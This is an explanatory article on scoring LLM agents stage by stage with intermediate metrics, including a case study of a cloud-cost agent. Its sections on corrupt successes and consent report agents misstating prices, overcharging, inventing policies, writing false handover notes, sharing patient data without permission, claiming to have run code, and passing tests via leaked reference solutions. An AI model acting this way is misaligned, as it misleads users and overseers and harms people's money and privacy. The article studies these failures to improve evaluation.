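# Scoring an AI agent stage by stage: intermediate metrics and finding where ReAct-style pipelines fail

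## What is a ReAct-style agent, and what can be measured in it?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task in many steps, using software tools. Such agents repair code, book flights and answer questions that take several searches. Evaluators usually count how many tasks in a set an agent completes. Intermediate metrics instead score part of the work, such as the plan or a single database query, regardless of the final answer. Evaluators use them mainly to find where an agent went wrong. An agent that gives a wrong answer may have planned badly, or it may have planned well and then misread what a tool returned, and the two faults need different repairs.

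The language model only produces text. A second piece of software, the harness, gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, runs the tool calls in the model's output, and feeds the results back. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and the model together, so the harness can also cause a bad score.

A tool is any function that the harness can run, such as a web search, a database query or a command that sends an email. A tool call is a short piece of structured text in which the model names the tool and supplies its arguments, as in search[Arthur's Magazine]. *Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) breaks the process into five parts. The model has to recognise that the request needs a tool, pick the right one and take the argument values from the conversation. The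 harness then runs the function, and the model works the output into its reply. Even a small error may make a call useless, for example if the model picks the right search tool but misspells the name it is looking up.

### The ReAct loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposed the loop that agents of this kind run on. The name joins "reasoning" and "acting", which earlier work had mostly kept separate. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning but has no contact with the outside world, so a fact it invents early on can carry through to the answer. Other systems took actions without writing out any reasoning between them.

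A ReAct agent works in a repeating cycle. It writes a thought, a passage of ordinary language about what it knows and what to do next, then takes an action, usually a tool call, and reads the observation, which is whatever the tool returned. All of this goes into the context, the text that the model receives at the next step. The cycle repeats until the agent gives an answer or cannot go on. *SemaClaw* (2026) attributes the design's value to self-correction, because the agent can change course in its next thought when an observation contradicts what it expected.

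Yao and colleagues also put this formally. At step t the agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) of the observations and actions so far, and it chooses its next action aₜ from a set A according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ). In an ordinary agent, A holds only actions on the environment, such as searches. ReAct enlarges it to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, and a thought is an element of L. A thought doesn't change the environment or bring back an observation. It only adds to the context, so cₜ₊₁ is cₜ followed by the thought, and later steps can use it.

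One of their examples comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. It asks which magazine started first, Arthur's Magazine or First for Women. The agent has three tools. The search tool returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or the titles of similar pages if the page does not exist. The lookup tool finds the next sentence on a page that contains a given string, and the finish tool ends the run with an answer. The run takes three turns, here in shortened form:

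| Turn | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for both magazines and find which started first | search[Arthur's Magazine] | An American literary periodical from Philadelphia, 1844–1846 |
| 2 | Arthur's Magazine began in 1844; First for Women is next | search[First for Women] | A women's magazine from Bauer Media Group, begun in 1989 |
| 3 | 1844 is earlier than 1989, so the answer is Arthur's Magazine | finish[Arthur's Magazine] | None; the run ends |

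The recorded sequence of thoughts, actions and observations is the trace of the run. Many papers call it a "trajectory", and Anthropic prefers "transcript". This trace is tidy because Yao and colleagues wrote it by hand, as one of six examples they put in the prompt for the model to imitate. Traces from real runs are often longer and less regular. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, a task can take more than 50 steps. The model decided when to write a thought, and many actions had none. Even so, the best ReAct prompt solved 71 per cent of the games, against 45 per cent for the best prompt without thoughts.

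Agents still use the loop with newer models than those of 2022. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found some version of the loop in all of them.

### From one loop to four stages

A plain ReAct agent may have no plan beyond its latest thought. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this lets the agent change direction after any observation, but it also makes the agent short-sighted, and it can get stuck in loops. The alternative is plan-and-execute, in which the model writes a full list of steps, works through them, and replans if a step fails. This takes less computation because the model does not have to reason afresh at every step, but an early failure can invalidate the rest of the list. The guide also describes a hybrid, with a high-level plan and a ReAct loop inside each step. The plan modes that *Harness Engineering*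 found in coding agents also add planning to a ReAct loop.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) compared a flat ReAct agent with one that writes a plan first and passes it to the same ReAct loop. The plan is only added to the context as text, and nothing in the software forces the agent to follow it. An agent can therefore ignore a good plan or follow a bad one exactly, so they score plan quality (how well the plan suits the task) separately from plan adherence (how far the agent's actions carry out the plan).

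Pipelines that collect data from several places may add an analysis step after the loop to combine the results and write the answer. *FinOps Agent* (Vo, Kesarwani and colleagues, 2025) describes a cloud-cost system built at IBM on this pattern, with one agent to plan, one to retrieve data and one to analyse it.

A pipeline of this shape has four stages to measure:

- Planning is the choice of steps and their order.
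- Plan execution is the carrying out of those steps.
- Tool use is the individual calls, each with its tool and its arguments.
- Data consolidation is the merging of results from several calls or sources into one consistent set of facts.

Plan execution and tool use overlap because most steps in a plan are tool calls. But plan execution metrics measure whether the planned steps took place without error, while tool use metrics measure whether each call was the right one to make. If a plan names the wrong tool, an agent can execute that step without error and still make the wrong call.

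Even the three turns about the magazines contain all four stages. The plan is in the first thought, which is to look up both magazines and then compare them. To assess plan execution, an evaluator can check the sequence of actions, two searches and a finish, against that plan. Tool use is visible in each action and its observation, which show the tool's name, the argument, and whether the returned page contained a starting date. Consolidation happens in the third thought, where the agent compares 1844 from one page with 1989 from the other.

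One stage of this run could fail while the others worked. If the first thought proposed looking up only one magazine, the plan would be at fault. If the plan named both but the agent answered after a single search, the execution would be at fault. A search for a misspelt title might return a list of similar titles and no date. If the third thought compared 1989 with 1846, the year Arthur's Magazine ended, the consolidation would be wrong but the answer would still be right.

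Logged actions and observations are firmer evidence than thoughts, which are text the model wrote about its own work. *GroundEval* (2026) notes that such text is not always faithful to the reasoning that produced the answer, so its method scores only what an outsider can observe in the trace. Tool use and plan execution are well suited to this method. In a plain ReAct agent, planning and consolidation appear mostly in the thoughts. This is a practical reason to add a separate planner and a separate analysis step, since each produces its own output that an evaluator can score.

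### Kinds of metric

A final-answer metric scores only the agent's last output or the state that the run leaves behind. These two can disagree. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may announce at the end that the booking succeeded, but the outcome that counts is whether a reservation exists in the database. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026, the later edition) describes how the check varies with the task: unit tests for code, a comparison between the database and the correct end state for customer service, and a match against the known answer for questions with short answers. The magazine question needs only the last of these.

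An intermediate metric scores one stage or step. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives each run a Task Score for what the agent achieved and a Process Score for how it got there. The Process Score rates every turn on goal alignment, efficiency, use of information and verification of results. Over more than 16,000 runs with 21 models, verification was consistently the weak point, which the Task Score alone could not have shown.

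Metrics also differ in what they compare the run with. A reference-based metric uses a standard fixed in advance. For a final answer, this is the correct answer; for a plan or a series of tool calls, it is a version that experts wrote or approved. A reference for the magazine question might be a search for Arthur's Magazine, a search for First for Women, and a finish. The score then depends heavily on the matching rule, and Yehudai and colleagues list exact, partial, unordered and subset matching among the options in current software. An agent that looked up First for Women first would fail an exact match, even though the order doesn't affect the answer, but would pass an unordered one. An agent that found both dates on a third page would fail both.

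Anthropic's engineers found that tests for a fixed sequence of tool calls were too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test designers did not foresee. They often prefer to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took. They still read traces routinely, and when a run fails, they use the trace to find out whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution.

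A reference-free metric needs no prepared answer or path. Ordinary code can compute some of these metrics, such as the number of turns, the amount of text generated, or whether a call's arguments fit the format the tool accepts. For qualities like coherence or progress towards the goal, evaluators usually use an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores another model's output or trace, typically by written criteria in its prompt. The judge can handle free text that no matching rule covers, but its scores can vary between runs and need calibration against human experts.

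Yehudai and colleagues describe a trade-off between scoring against references and using judges. References give precise, repeatable scores, but someone has to write them, and most tasks allow several good paths. Judges are more flexible but less reliable.

### From task success towards traces

Task completion is still the most common metric in the benchmarks that the 2026 survey covers, but scoring single steps is not new. Early tool-use benchmarks tested one call at a time, with the parameters spelled out in the request. Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark for web agents, compared each predicted action with a correct one, but on stored pages, where a wrong click has no consequences. Later benchmarks let the agent's actions change the environment, so errors compound as they do in real use. Some of these more realistic benchmarks score more coarsely. For example, τ-Bench, which simulates customer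 service, checks only the end state, so it misses policy violations and errors in the conversation.

Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect ReAct runs on HotpotQA and labelled each one by hand. Among the incorrect runs, 47 per cent had reasoning errors, including runs that kept repeating the same steps, and 23 per cent had searches that returned nothing useful. Another 29 per cent were not really failures, since the agent's answer was right but did not match the reference wording. The final-answer metric had counted all three groups as incorrect. Among the correct runs, 6 per cent relied on invented reasoning or facts.

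People can read a hundred traces for a research paper, but not the thousands that a product generates each day, so software now does part of the work. Of the eight evaluation frameworks that Yehudai and colleagues compare in their survey, seven can score individual steps and three can assess a whole trajectory. Most step scores treat each action in isolation, although later steps depend on earlier ones. Many methods also call a judge several times per trace, which raises the cost. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design that needs only one call. According to the survey, current frameworks analyze single traces well, but they do not yet find the root causes of failure across large collections of runs, and they cannot establish that a particular step caused a difference in outcome.

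## What does a score on the final answer fail to show?

A final-answer metric can mark an answer wrong without showing which stage of the run failed. It can also mark an answer right even though the agent broke a rule or misled the user while producing it.

### Wrong answers with an unknown cause

Suppose a pipeline has the four stages of planning, plan execution, tool use and data consolidation, and its answer is right only if all four succeed. If each stage succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the pipeline gets 0.95⁴ ≈ 81 per cent of its answers right. Now suppose another pipeline has three stages that never fail and a consolidation stage that succeeds 81 per cent of the time. It also gets 81 per cent right. Over a thousand tasks, the two would differ by about five wrong answers, which is well within chance variation. But they respond very differently to repairs:

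| Repair | Success with four stages at 95% | Success with three perfect stages and consolidation at 81% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 81% |
| Make planning perfect | 86% | 81% |
| Make consolidation perfect | 86% | 100% |

The engineers can't tell from the 81 per cent score whether all four stages are slightly unreliable or only consolidation is weak. In the first case, they have to improve every stage, because no single repair adds more than about four points. In the second, work on the planner would not raise the score.

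Unlike the stages in the example, real stages are rarely independent. A bad plan makes later errors more likely, so evaluators may measure a stage's success only over the runs in which the earlier stages succeeded. An answer can also be right even though a stage failed, as when an agent compares the wrong dates for two magazines and still names the older one.

Real agents also fail the same task for very different reasons. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) asked three agents how many points the drivers over 28 scored at the Formula One race after the one where Kimi Räikkönen famously told his team to leave him alone. They wrote a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions about the steps a careful agent would take, and an LLM judge answered them from the full trace. The compliance score is the percentage of yes answers, with extra weight on the steps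 that are riskiest to skip.

Two of the agents got the answer wrong, so an accuracy score records the same failure for both. The agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini model scored 25 for compliance. It never looked up the 2012 race calendar, so it picked the wrong race, and then it wrote as if it had run code to add up the points. The agent on GPT-4.1-mini scored 97. It did the research methodically but made a mistake picking out the drivers over 28, possibly because its trace had grown to 750,000 tokens (word fragments). An engineer would want to make the o3-mini agent use its tools and to cut down what the GPT-4.1-mini agent has to read.

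An experiment can sometimes show which stage is weak. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested agents on 47 simulated cases, adapted from real ones, in which the agent helps a patient get care by dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 29.8 per cent of its runs and Muse Spark 1.2 44.0 per cent. These pass rates don't show whether the agents failed to work out what to do or knew what to do and did it badly. When the researchers supplied a route that they had checked in advance, the pass rates rose to 91.5 and 97.2 per cent respectively. The agents could usually carry out a good plan, so their low scores came mostly from failing to find one.

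Ties on a leaderboard can hide differences too. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 tasks from nine areas of business, such as retail, payments and travel. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B and GPT-4.1 Nano each completed 357 tasks, but GPT-4.1 Nano was better at retail (81.1 per cent against 73.7) and worse at customer support (32.0 per cent against 41.6). For every system, the largest group of failures was runs in which the agent had not taken the required actions. However, the rule for sorting failures favours this result, because it puts a run with several kinds of failure in the action group first.

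### Right answers by a faulty route

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the correct end state but breaks a rule along the way. They applied their method for finding such runs, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, to τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that mainly checks the final state of a database. The agent handles orders, returns and exchanges in the retail tasks and books, changes and cancels flights in the airline tasks. Each domain has a written policy that the agent must follow.

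The researchers ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on every task, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. A GPT-5 judge then used the policy, the correct solution and the full transcript to mark the turns where the agent had gone wrong.

Many trace checks test only whether the agent made the right calls. Cao and colleagues also check whether its calls and messages agree with the policy and the data. In slightly simplified notation, the agent's behaviour at step t is Aₜ = (Rₜ, Wₜ, Cₜ), where Rₜ stands for calls that read data, Wₜ for calls that change it, and Cₜ for messages to the customer. P is the policy, and S≤ₜ is everything the tools have returned up to step t. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and ∀t means "at every step".

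| Check | Formula | A failure in the airline runs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance: the agent's actions obey the policy | I_pc = 1[∀t: Aₜ satisfies P] | Mistral changed the destination of a booking, which the policy forbids |
| Policy faithfulness: the agent describes the policy correctly | I_pf = 1[∀t: policy claims in Cₜ ⊆ P] | Kimi told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation period that does not exist |
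| Execution consistency: the agent's account of its actions matches its calls | I_ec = 1[∀t: action claims in Cₜ ↔ (Rₜ, Wₜ)] | A customer agreed to a transfer to a human, and GPT-5 did not make the call |
| Data faithfulness: the facts the agent gives come from its tools | I_df = 1[∀t: data in Cₜ ⊆ S≤ₜ] | Kimi gave 5 p.m. as the departure time of a flight that leaves at 11 p.m. |

Two more checks concern the customer: whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes (I_intent) and whether it dealt with every direct question (I_qf). If U is 1 for a run that τ-bench counts as a success and 0 for any other, the stricter score is

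U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf.

Every factor is 0 or 1, so a single violation makes the whole task count as a failure, however well the agent did otherwise. The results below also include Pass^4, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all four trials.

| Domain | Model | Success rate | Success rate with the six checks | Pass^4 | Pass^4 with the six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
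| Retail | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27 and 78 per cent of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. GPT-5 had the lowest share and Mistral the highest. In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on τ-bench's own metric but lower once the checks applied. Pass^4 falls especially steeply because an agent now has to finish the task four times without a violation.

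In one airline run, a customer asked Mistral to upgrade a ticket. The agent told him that he had paid $131, although its tool had returned $161. It then estimated the new fare without looking it up and quoted a difference of $69. He agreed to pay that, but the agent charged him $209 and told him the real figure only afterwards. The task called for that upgrade, so the run got full marks.

In another run, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but still described her as a Gold member in its note when it passed the case to a human colleague. This run also got full marks, because the agent had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. A colleague who trusted the note might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

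The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had marked as corrupt: 32 from GPT-5, 36 from Kimi and 63 from Mistral. They agreed with the judge on 124. In the other seven, the judge had misread the transcript or blamed the agent for something the simulation did. The three models had different weaknesses. Actions against the policy were GPT-5's most common violation, at 35 per cent. False statements about the policy made up 48 per cent of Kimi's violations, and wrong or invented data made up 28 per cent of Mistral's.

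GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and it did best. The hand analysis offers some reassurance, because it confirmed the judge's findings about equally often for all three models (94 to 95 per cent). But the researchers read only the airline successes that the judge had flagged, so they could not have detected whether GPT-5 missed more violations in its own transcripts than in the others'.

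### When the reply is right and the transaction is wrong

The narrowest final-answer metric scores only what the agent tells the user. Banerjee and colleagues measured how much such a metric can mislead. Each task in CRM-Agent-Bench has a list of checks, which can cover the actions the agent must take, their arguments, their order, the content of the reply, the final state of the records, and things the agent must not do. A run succeeds only if it passes every check.

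For four systems, the researchers compared this strict score with one based on the reply alone, which was 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points higher. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, scored 94.4 per cent on its replies and 83.6 per cent on the full set of checks.

Part of the gap arises because only 402 of the 555 tasks have a check on the reply, so the reply-only score passes the other 153 automatically. A check of the records' final state, which is also a final-answer metric, would catch some of the hidden failures. The gap of 10.5 to 11.0 points is therefore the error from grading replies alone, not a measure of how much intermediate metrics add to a check of the final state.

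One of the published traces shows why an evaluator still needs to check the end state. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to process a $15.50 payment, send a receipt, award 155 loyalty points and log the transaction. It did all four and correctly reported the points. The simulated customer then pressed the agent for details that its tools had not returned. The agent wrongly said it had made up the earlier result, and on a later turn it ran the whole checkout again, so the account ended up with 310 points instead of 155. Only the check on the final balance failed. The checks on actions, arguments, order and reply all passed, and the LLM judge, which received only the user's instruction and the agent's replies, did not detect the contradiction in those replies.

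An agent can also avoid every forbidden action and still fail the task. In 165 of the tasks, the list of checks includes something the agent must not do or change. The sixteen systems respected these prohibitions in 91.2 per cent of runs but passed the full list in only 66.8 per cent. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the best record on prohibitions but ranked fourteenth overall. It also made the fewest tool calls, which gave it fewer chances to break a rule.

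### Is a correct outcome all that a user needs?

Someone who asks an agent to change a flight and gets the change may not care how the agent made it. On this view, a correct end state is enough, and checks on the procedure penalize agents for details that don't matter.

Some violations do seem harmless. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked at 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found at least one violation in 48 of them (83 per cent). Very commonly, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the rules forbid but which need not affect the result. In other cases, the agent did a sum itself instead of calling the required calculator, such as $248 + $259 = $507, which is correct.

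The third agent in the Formula One test, which ran on GPT-4.1, got the right answer, but its compliance score was 84 because it added up the points without running code. Gritta and colleagues argue that a shortcut like this is unacceptable in critical work such as medicine or finance, because a correct result can hide an unreliable method.

Their own study is too small to show that agents with better compliance give better answers. It covered 20 tasks, 15 of them from the public benchmark GAIA. The o3-mini agent got one more of those 15 right than the GPT-4.1-mini agent (40 per cent against 33), although its compliance score was lower (44 against 70).

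The $209 upgrade is harder to excuse, because the customer had agreed to pay $69. The charge can fairly be counted as part of the outcome, in which case τ-bench should have checked it against what the customer had accepted. The same argument covers many of the corrupt successes. A false departure time is a bad outcome if the outcome includes what the customer believes at the end, as is a false Gold membership if it includes what a colleague reads in a handover note. But an evaluator has to read the conversation to find these errors, which means evaluating more than the end state.

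Even on this wider definition, the end state does not show whether the agent had permission to act. In BABA-Bench, the agent needs a patient's consent before it shares the patient's records, and software checks for that consent when the agent acts. Vasudevan and colleagues ran 14 models three times on each case. Of the 921 runs that achieved every required outcome, 254 (28 per cent) broke at least one rule, and in 164 of those the agent acted without the necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 achieved every required outcome in 81.6 per cent of its runs, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5 per cent of them. The grading did not use an LLM judge.

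In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter gave Claude Opus 5 permission to contact his primary care office. The agent booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and told it he had signed a consent form for this, but the form covered only the primary care office. Across all the models, sixteen runs achieved the required outcomes in this case, and all sixteen broke a rule. An agent cannot take back personal details once it has shared them. The end state is the same whether or not the patient agreed to the sharing.

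Among the runs that achieved the outcomes, those with a violation averaged 80 steps and those without averaged 56, so the violations did not save the agents any work. Agents often broke the consent rule even after opening the guide that explained it.

The objection is therefore reasonable when the steps affect nobody, as in the question about the two magazines, but it fails when they affect someone's money, privacy or legal rights. Some newer benchmarks score the outcome and the process separately. In a banking task from *CXBench* (2026), one checker inspects the dispute the agent filed, and a separate grader assesses whether the agent made the required disclosures first. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on medical records, also scores the two separately. An agent can reach the right verdict through a shortcut, or investigate soundly and still reach the wrong verdict because of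 one misreading.

### Errors in the benchmarks

A final-answer score can also be wrong because the benchmark contains an error. In one τ²-bench task, a customer asked for the total cost of her other upcoming flights. The agent correctly answered $402 + $306 = $708, and its tool calls and the final database were also correct. The run still failed because the checker required the reply to contain "1628". *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives this as an example of an incorrect expected answer in a test.

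Such errors can affect a large part of a benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6 per cent of the benchmark's programming problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found a similar problem in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. OSWorld's checkers missed valid alternative solutions in 14.0 per cent of the audited failures, and one task was impossible to complete in the released version.

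Scores can also be too high. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs and found that in some of them the agent had passed without doing the intended work, often by finding the reference solution in a project's version history.

Cao and colleagues found a τ-bench task whose scoring could pass a bad run and fail a good one. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel or change a ticket, and the policy allowed neither. GPT-5 tried to transfer her to a human against her wishes but otherwise handled the request well, refusing both changes and offering her a new booking for $186, which the policy allowed. The simulated customer accepted in a message that also ended the conversation, so the agent never got to make the booking. The run received full marks because the database had not changed. Making the booking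 would have brought the score to zero, because the checker treated any change to the database as a failure. On the same task, Mistral promised the customer a cancellation that the policy forbids. It also got full marks, because the conversation ended before it could carry out the promise.

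## What did stage metrics show about one cloud-cost agent?

Vo and colleagues scored IBM's cloud-cost agent on planning, plan execution, tool use and data consolidation, as well as on its final recommendations. They ran five language models in the same pipeline to compare where each failed. The study is small and some of its numbers conflict, but it covers all four stages with very simple metrics and includes a printout of one run, so readers can check what the metrics would miss.

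### The task and the agent

FinOps, short for finance and operations, is the practice of managing what an organisation spends on cloud computing. The people who do this work have to combine data from systems that use different formats and names. The study includes two of these systems, both made by IBM: Turbonomic, which monitors how much of its capacity each machine uses and suggests changes such as moving to a smaller machine, and Apptio, which tracks spending.

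The agent received one request, to review the pending recommendations for saving resources and money so that a new product could launch without a budget increase. A specialist might look for idle or oversized machines and for jumps in spending that business growth doesn't explain, or commit to a certain amount of use in return for a discount from the cloud provider. The agent should output a set of records in ServiceNow, a system that companies use to assign and log IT work.

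Of the pipeline's three agents, the planning agent also supervises the retrieval and analysis agents, and it can change the plan as results come in. The retrieval agent has six tools:

| Tool | Source | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| get_applications_names | Turbonomic | The names of the organisation's business applications |
| get_entities | Turbonomic | The machines, containers and storage that an application runs on |
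| get_actions | Turbonomic | Suggested changes, such as resizing or moving a machine |
| get_spending_anomaly_events | Apptio | Unusual spending |
| get_rightsizing_recommendations | Apptio | Better sizes for machines, given how much they are in use |
| get_commitment_recommendations | Apptio | Discounts available for committed use |

The agent writes its data requests in plain English, such as "Get Applications from Turbonomic". A language model translates each request into GraphQL, a query language in which the caller lists the exact fields to return. A retrieval can therefore go wrong in the agent's request or in the translation. The system checks each query against a schema, which lists the valid queries and fields. If the query does not match the schema, the agent receives the error as an observation and tries again.

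Two FinOps specialists helped define the expert ground truth, a single reference plan with the best sequence of steps for this request. The researchers also built mock data to stand in for Turbonomic and Apptio, with cost anomalies and savings opportunities for the agent to find. They print a nine-step plan that gpt-4o wrote, but not the experts' plan. The first six steps use the six tools in turn, starting with the application names and then the entities behind each application. In step seven, the agent investigates each recommendation. In the last two, it creates ServiceNow records, for audit if the FinOps team can make the change alone, and otherwise as tasks for the engineers who keep the systems running.

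### The eight metrics

Each model ran the request ten times with the same prompts. Vo and colleagues scored the runs on eight metrics:

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Execution time | Average length of a run, in seconds |
| Computational efficiency | Average number of ReAct iterations in a run (fewer is better) |
| Tool recognition latency | Average iteration at which the agent has recognised all the available tools |
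| Planning accuracy | Percentage of runs in which the plan matched the experts' sequence |
| Plan execution accuracy | Percentage of runs in which the agent carried out every step of the plan without error |
| Task completion rate | Proportion of the six data retrieval tasks that succeeded |
| Data consolidation accuracy | Success rate in correctly merging data from several sources |
| Recommendation accuracy | Percentage of runs that produced valid ServiceNow records |

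Only recommendation accuracy measures the final answer. The task completion rate measures intermediate steps, because a "task" here is a single retrieval, such as fetching the spending anomalies.

Planning accuracy measures whether the agent's plan matches one sequence, but the researchers do not say how they judged a match. If they required an exact match, an agent could be penalised for fetching commitment discounts before spending anomalies, even though neither step depends on the other's result.

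They also don't define what counts as recognising a tool. Recognising a tool can't mean calling it, because Granite-8b has a latency of 1 but completed fewer than two retrievals in an average run. In the printed gpt-4o run, the agent's first message lists the tools, and the metric may detect that list. If so, a latency of 1 means that the model took in the list of tools from its instructions. The model may still pick the wrong tool later or give it the wrong arguments.

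The definition of plan execution accuracy also leaves open whether a run counts as a success when the agent perfectly carries out a bad plan. This matters little for the three models that always matched the experts' plan, but a lot for llama-405b, which usually didn't.

### Where each model failed

All five models date from 2024 and are now far behind the best available, so their scores are mainly useful as an example of how to diagnose an agent's failures.

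| Model | Time (s) | Iterations | Tool recognition latency | Planning | Plan execution | Retrieval tasks completed | Consolidation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 93 | 6 | 1 | 100% | 76% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 93 | 7 | 1 | 100% | 78% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-8b | 93 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 37% | 28% | 80% | 60% |
| mistral-large | 302 | 18 | 9 | 60% | 51% | 55% | 80% | 80% |
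| llama-405b | 312 | 9 | 5 | 35% | 22% | 16% | 60% | 60% |

Granite-8b and llama-405b both scored 60 per cent on recommendations, but Granite-8b always wrote the expected plan, while llama-405b did so about a third of the time. An evaluator who saw only the recommendation scores would rate the two models as equal.

Granite stopped after two iterations on average and completed about 1.7 of six retrievals per run, or 28 per cent. It seems to have planned well but stopped before carrying out most of the plan. llama-405b ran for nine iterations but completed only about one retrieval, so most of its iterations produced no usable data. An engineer might change Granite's harness to reject an answer until every planned retrieval has taken place. That change would do little for llama-405b, which needs a better plan and probably help with its queries. The engineer would have to read its traces to find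 out why the retrievals failed.

The two OpenAI models also tie on the final metric, at 100 per cent. They tie on planning and consolidation too, but gpt-4o averaged about 5.4 of the six retrievals per run and gpt-4o-mini about 3.5. Someone choosing between them on recommendation accuracy would pick gpt-4o-mini because it is cheaper, without learning that its recommendations are based on much less data.

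mistral-large took nine iterations to recognise its tools, half of its average run. Its plan matched in only 60 per cent of runs. Yet it completed about twice as many retrievals as Granite and produced valid records more often.

Execution time is less informative. gpt-4o, gpt-4o-mini and Granite all averaged 93 seconds, although Granite went through far fewer iterations. Vo and colleagues suspect that a rate limit on requests explains the equal times, in which case they reflect the hosting service.

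### Do the scores fit their definitions?

A percentage of ten runs must be a multiple of ten. An agent that carries out the whole plan in seven runs scores 70 per cent, and one that does so in eight scores 80, so a score of 76 is impossible. None of the five plan execution scores is a multiple of ten, and neither is llama-405b's 35 per cent for planning. All the consolidation and recommendation scores are multiples of ten.

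For retrieval, ten runs of six tasks each make 60 tasks. gpt-4o's 90 per cent is 54 of them. Unless the researchers counted something other than six tasks per run, gpt-4o-mini's 59 per cent is also impossible, because 35 successes would be 58 per cent and 36 would be 60.

The columns also conflict with one another. If gpt-4o-mini carried out every step without error in 78 per cent of its runs, and its plan included all six retrievals, as gpt-4o's printed plan does, then all six succeeded in those runs. Its retrieval score must therefore be at least 78 per cent, but it is 59 per cent. Granite and llama-405b have the same problem. Granite's scores are 37 per cent for error-free execution and 28 per cent for retrieval, and llama-405b's are 22 and 16 per cent.

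llama-405b's consolidation score is also hard to explain. A retrieval rate of 16 per cent is about ten successful retrievals in ten runs. To merge data from two sources, a run needs at least two retrievals, so six successful runs would need twelve. Perhaps a run could pass by neatly arranging whatever data it had, even from one source.

The most likely explanation for the odd percentages is partial credit, with each run scored on the proportion of steps that went well. An agent that completed seven steps of a nine-step plan in every run would then average 78 per cent without ever finishing the plan, although it would score zero under the printed definition. A manager who reads that gpt-4o has a plan execution accuracy of 76 per cent will probably assume that about three runs in four finish without a fault, but the true number could be much lower.

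Even with partial credit, some conflicts remain. With a nine-step plan, an agent that completes 3.5 of the six retrievals and all three remaining steps scores 72 per cent, below gpt-4o-mini's 78. The run-by-run scores would resolve this, but the paper gives only averages.

Most of these doubts do not change the diagnosis of Granite and llama-405b. Under either reading of the planning score, Granite matched the experts' plan far more often than llama-405b did. The small differences in plan execution, such as 76 versus 78 per cent, are too uncertain to interpret.

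### What can ten runs establish?

Even a perfect score is weak evidence when it comes from ten runs. If an agent succeeds with probability θ on each run, independently of the others, it succeeds ten times in a row with probability θ¹⁰. A 95 per cent confidence interval leaves 2.5 per cent on each side, so its lower end is the θ for which

θ¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives θ = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69.

An agent that fails three times in ten would therefore still get a perfect score by luck about 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03).

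This is the Clopper–Pearson interval, one of several that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compare in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They prefer the Wilson interval, because Clopper–Pearson tends to be wider than necessary. They mainly criticize the usual error bar, which assumes that averages follow a normal distribution. For a success rate p over N runs, that error bar is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N). At p = 1 the square root is zero, so ten successes in ten runs give an error bar of zero width, even though they don't prove that the agent never fails.

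| Successes in ten runs | Usual error bar | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 8 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% | 44% to 97% |
| 6 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |

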